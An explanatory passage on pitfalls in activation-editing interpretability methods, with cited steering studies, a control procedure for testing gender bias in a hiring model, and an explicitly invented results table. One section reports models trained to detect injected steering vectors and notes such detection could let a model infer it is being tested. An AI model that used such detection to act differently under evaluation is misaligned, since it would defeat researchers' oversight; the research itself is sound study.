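Distributed alignment search rotates the activations before the swap. If researchers allow any reversible mapping instead of a rotation, a successful swap may be weak evidence about the model. Different texts normally produce different activations, so a flexible enough mapping can assign each activation whatever value the researchers' account of the model requires. After the swap, the mapping can return an activation that makes the model give the predicted answer, so every swap succeeds even if the account is wrong.

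Sutter and colleagues raised this objection in 2025. Tanyel and Ayvaz report that Sutter and colleagues found that, even with a linear mapping, the share of successful swaps was sometimes higher than the network's own accuracy on the task. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the mapping may have learned the task.

Testing on new texts doesn't fully solve the problem, because a mapping that has learned the task will work on those too. The firm could instead train the same kind of mapping on an untrained network, or on an obviously false explanation, such as that the verdict depends on whether the candidate's surname has an even number of letters. If these swaps succeed as often as the gender swaps, the gender result is not evidence that the model uses gender.

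### Concepts that survive the edit

If an edit meant to erase a concept doesn't change the model's output, the concept may have survived in a form the method can't remove. Suppose a model represents gender with two numbers, which are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for women and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for men, all equally often. Both groups average (0, 0), so a linear method removes nothing. A later component that multiplies the two numbers still gets 1 for every woman and −1 for every man.

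The firm can check for leftover information about gender by asking the model whether the candidate is a man or a woman. If the model still answers correctly after the edit, some of that information remains and the model can use it.

Later layers can also rebuild the concept or compensate for its loss. To check for rebuilding, the firm could hold gender at its new value in every later layer, much as the Jacobian lens researchers held one part of a concept fixed while swapping the rest. This larger edit needs controls that cover the same layers.

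### Steering that works only on average

Some directions work on one input but fail on another. Suppose an edit raises the probability of "Yes" by 0.10 for 70% of candidates and lowers it by 0.10 for the other 30%. The average effect is an increase of 0.04, although no candidate's probability changes by that amount.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for ways to predict when steering would be unreliable. He steered Llama 2 7B Chat with the difference in means, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Earlier work had found that such steering succeeded on some of these sets and failed on others, with some answers moving the wrong way.

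Each training pair gives a difference between two activations, and steering was more reliable when these differences pointed in similar directions. For example, the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1) average to (3, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with that average. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) average to (1, 0), but each has a similarity of only 0.32 with it. Both averages rescale to the same direction, but it represents the second set poorly. Steering also worked better when the positive and negative examples were well separated along the steering direction.

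Braun built steering vectors from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well overall, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. He concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents a behaviour. An edit may therefore fail only because the model represents the concept in a more complicated form.

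An edit's effect also depends on the training examples used to build its vector. Yang, Jiang and colleagues built each vector five times, each time from a different sample of 24 examples. On the smaller Gemma model, steering with the difference in means improved the overall score by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 2, less than the standard deviation of 0.039 between samples.

They also tested vectors built from English examples on requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the smaller model, the difference in means increased how strongly the replies expressed the concept by 0.31 points, both in English and in the other languages. But the loss of relevance to the request rose from 0.27 points in English to 0.61 in the other languages. An edit can thus seem to work on new texts while harming the replies much more than it did on the original ones.

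Barez and colleagues propose a score for whether an edit's effect, s, stays the same when the prompt is paraphrased:

consistency = 1 − (variance of s) / (average of s²)

Suppose the edit changes the probability of "Yes" by 0.04, 0.03 and 0.05 in three paraphrases of Margaret's prompt. The variance is about 0.00007 and the average square about 0.0017, so the consistency is 0.96. If the changes were 0.04, −0.03 and 0.02, the consistency would be 0.10. The full score averages this value over many prompts.

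### Changing an action without directing it

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to change a model's decisions by editing its activations. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, move through a grid drawn in text to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At each step the model reasoned in writing and then chose left, right, up or down. The researchers interrupted the reasoning, forced the model to choose, and edited the activations at up to 12 tokens just before the choice.

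Steering towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering with a random direction of the same length. Replacing the activations' values in a small subspace with those from another decision never produced the intended move. Replacing the whole activations at the same tokens did so in 20.8% of cases.

The researchers also skipped one attention or MLP block without targeting a particular move. This changed the move in up to 29.2% of cases, more than any of the targeted edits. Someone who counted only changed answers might conclude that the skipped block represented the choice, but skipping it may just have disrupted the model.

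By contrast, replacing the whole activations changed the move in 25.0% of cases and produced the intended move in 20.8%, so 83% of the changes were to the intended move. If the edit had only made the model choose at random among the other three moves, about a third of the changes would have been to the intended move. So the replaced activations carried information about the choice.

The failure of steering is harder to interpret. The researchers chose these tokens because a probe there could predict how decided the model was, which is different from which move it preferred. Replacing everything at the tokens also had a limited effect, perhaps because attention heads could still attend to the rest of the reasoning. Text edits were much more effective. Adding one sentence that named another move as correct made the model choose that move in 62.5% to 100% of cases, depending on how confident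 it had been.

Okcu and colleagues also had no direction known to work in this model, so they couldn't check that their procedure would succeed with an effective one. They conclude only that the edits they tested didn't reliably control the action, and that the model may still use the information.

### Models that detect the edit

If a model can detect an edit, it may respond to the edit as well as to the changed concept. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to report when someone had added a concept vector to their activations and to name the concept. On 121 concepts not used in training, the best model detected 95.5% of the added vectors and named the concept for 71.2%. None of the models gave a false alarm. Before training, no model detected more than 8.1% of the added vectors.

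This affects tests of evaluation awareness in particular. Researchers may try to suppress the belief "this is a test", but a model that detects the edit could infer that someone is testing it.

A comparison with random directions could miss this effect. One of the trained models, Gemma 2 9B, correctly ignored 94% of random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors. Detection also worked for vectors built by other methods, but only if they pointed in a similar direction to the training vectors. Researchers should therefore also inject vectors for unrelated concepts, which such a model would detect, and check whether its behaviour changes in the same way.

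Detection did not help the models resist the steering. The researchers steered models towards wrong answers to factual questions, at several strengths. Gemma 2 9B gave the intended wrong answer 14.1% of the time before the detection training and 39.6% after it. The increase is partly because strong steering often made models without the detection training write nonsense, which didn't count as the wrong answer. At the highest strength, 55% of Qwen 2.5 32B's replies were incoherent before the training.

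These models had special training, and the researchers added vectors rather than replacing one ordinary value with another. The models' reliable detection of those vectors is therefore not yet a reason to distrust every edit, but a model could learn to detect edits.

### A procedure for the hiring test

Barez and colleagues complain that many interpretability papers don't compare their methods with simple baselines such as random activations. They recommend checking whether a component is necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour, and whether the result is stable. For a test of whether gender affects a verdict, the controls fit into one procedure:

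1. Estimate the gender direction on one set of résumés, choose the layers and strength on a second, and run the test on a third.
2. Check that the edit changes the model's answer to "Is the candidate a man or a woman?"
3. Measure the change in the verdict when gender takes the average value for the other group.
4. Move the activations by the same distance along random directions.
5. Remove or exchange an unrelated concept, again moving the activations by the same distance.
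6. Repeat the gender edit at several strengths, including some inside the normal range.
7. Repeat it with new prompt templates.
8. Measure general ability and closely related judgements, such as the candidate's experience.
9. Restore the original gender and check that the effect disappears.
10. Compare the result with a counterfactual prompt, after allowing for a matched paraphrase.

Random directions are useful for detecting general fragility, but they are an easy control to pass. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, with any direction that a later component uses, so it may have no effect because it barely overlaps with anything the model uses. The direction for an unrelated concept is a harder test, because the model is more likely to use it.

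For the restoration step, the firm can set each woman's projection to the average for women. Like the main edit, this overwrites her individual value, but it keeps her gender. If it changes the verdict as much as setting her projection to the average for men does, gender did not cause the change.

### An invented set of results

Suppose the firm tests 400 women's résumés. The table shows the average change in the probability of "Yes", unless it says otherwise:

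| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Gender set to the average for men | +0.030 |
| Answer to "man or woman?" | changes in 97% of cases |
| 99 random directions | −0.006 to +0.007 |
| British spelling exchanged for American | +0.003 |
| Half the gender edit | +0.014 |
| Gender restored to the average for women | +0.002 |
| Score on exam questions | 71.2% before, 71.0% after |
| Name changed in the text, minus a matched paraphrase | +0.050 |
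| First new template | +0.027 |
| Second new template | −0.001 |
| Model's estimate of experience | 8.0 years before, 8.9 after |

The gender edit had a larger effect than all 99 random directions, which would happen only 1% of the time if it were no different from them. The spelling and restoration results make general damage an unlikely explanation. Half the edit had about half the effect, so the change doesn't depend on extreme activations. Changing the name in the text moved the verdict in the same direction. That effect was larger, which is consistent with the edit's result because the name also suggests age and other things.

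The firm also asks "man or woman?" on the second new template, where the edit changes the answer in only 35% of cases. The edit therefore didn't reliably change the model's representation of gender on that template, so the firm can't say whether the verdict there depended on gender.

The edit also fails the check on experience, because it raises the model's estimate of the candidates' experience by almost a year. When the firm removes the overlap with the experience direction and repeats the edit, the effect on the verdict falls from +0.030 to +0.018. The firm also retests the random directions at the new distance, and their effects are all still smaller than the edit's.

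The firm can conclude that, in the original template, the model's verdicts on these women depended on something it represents along the gender direction. The measured overlap with experience doesn't explain all of that dependence. Gender is the best explanation for the remaining 0.018, though another correlated concept could still contribute. The firm can't claim that gender alone accounts for 0.030, or that the result holds for every template.

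The other 0.012 could have two causes. The women in the training sample may have had less experience than the men, so that the direction captured experience as well as gender. Or the model may infer that women have less experience, which would make the 0.012 part of how it uses gender. To find out, the firm can estimate a new gender direction from men and women with equal experience. If editing along that direction still raises the model's estimate of experience, the second explanation becomes more likely.
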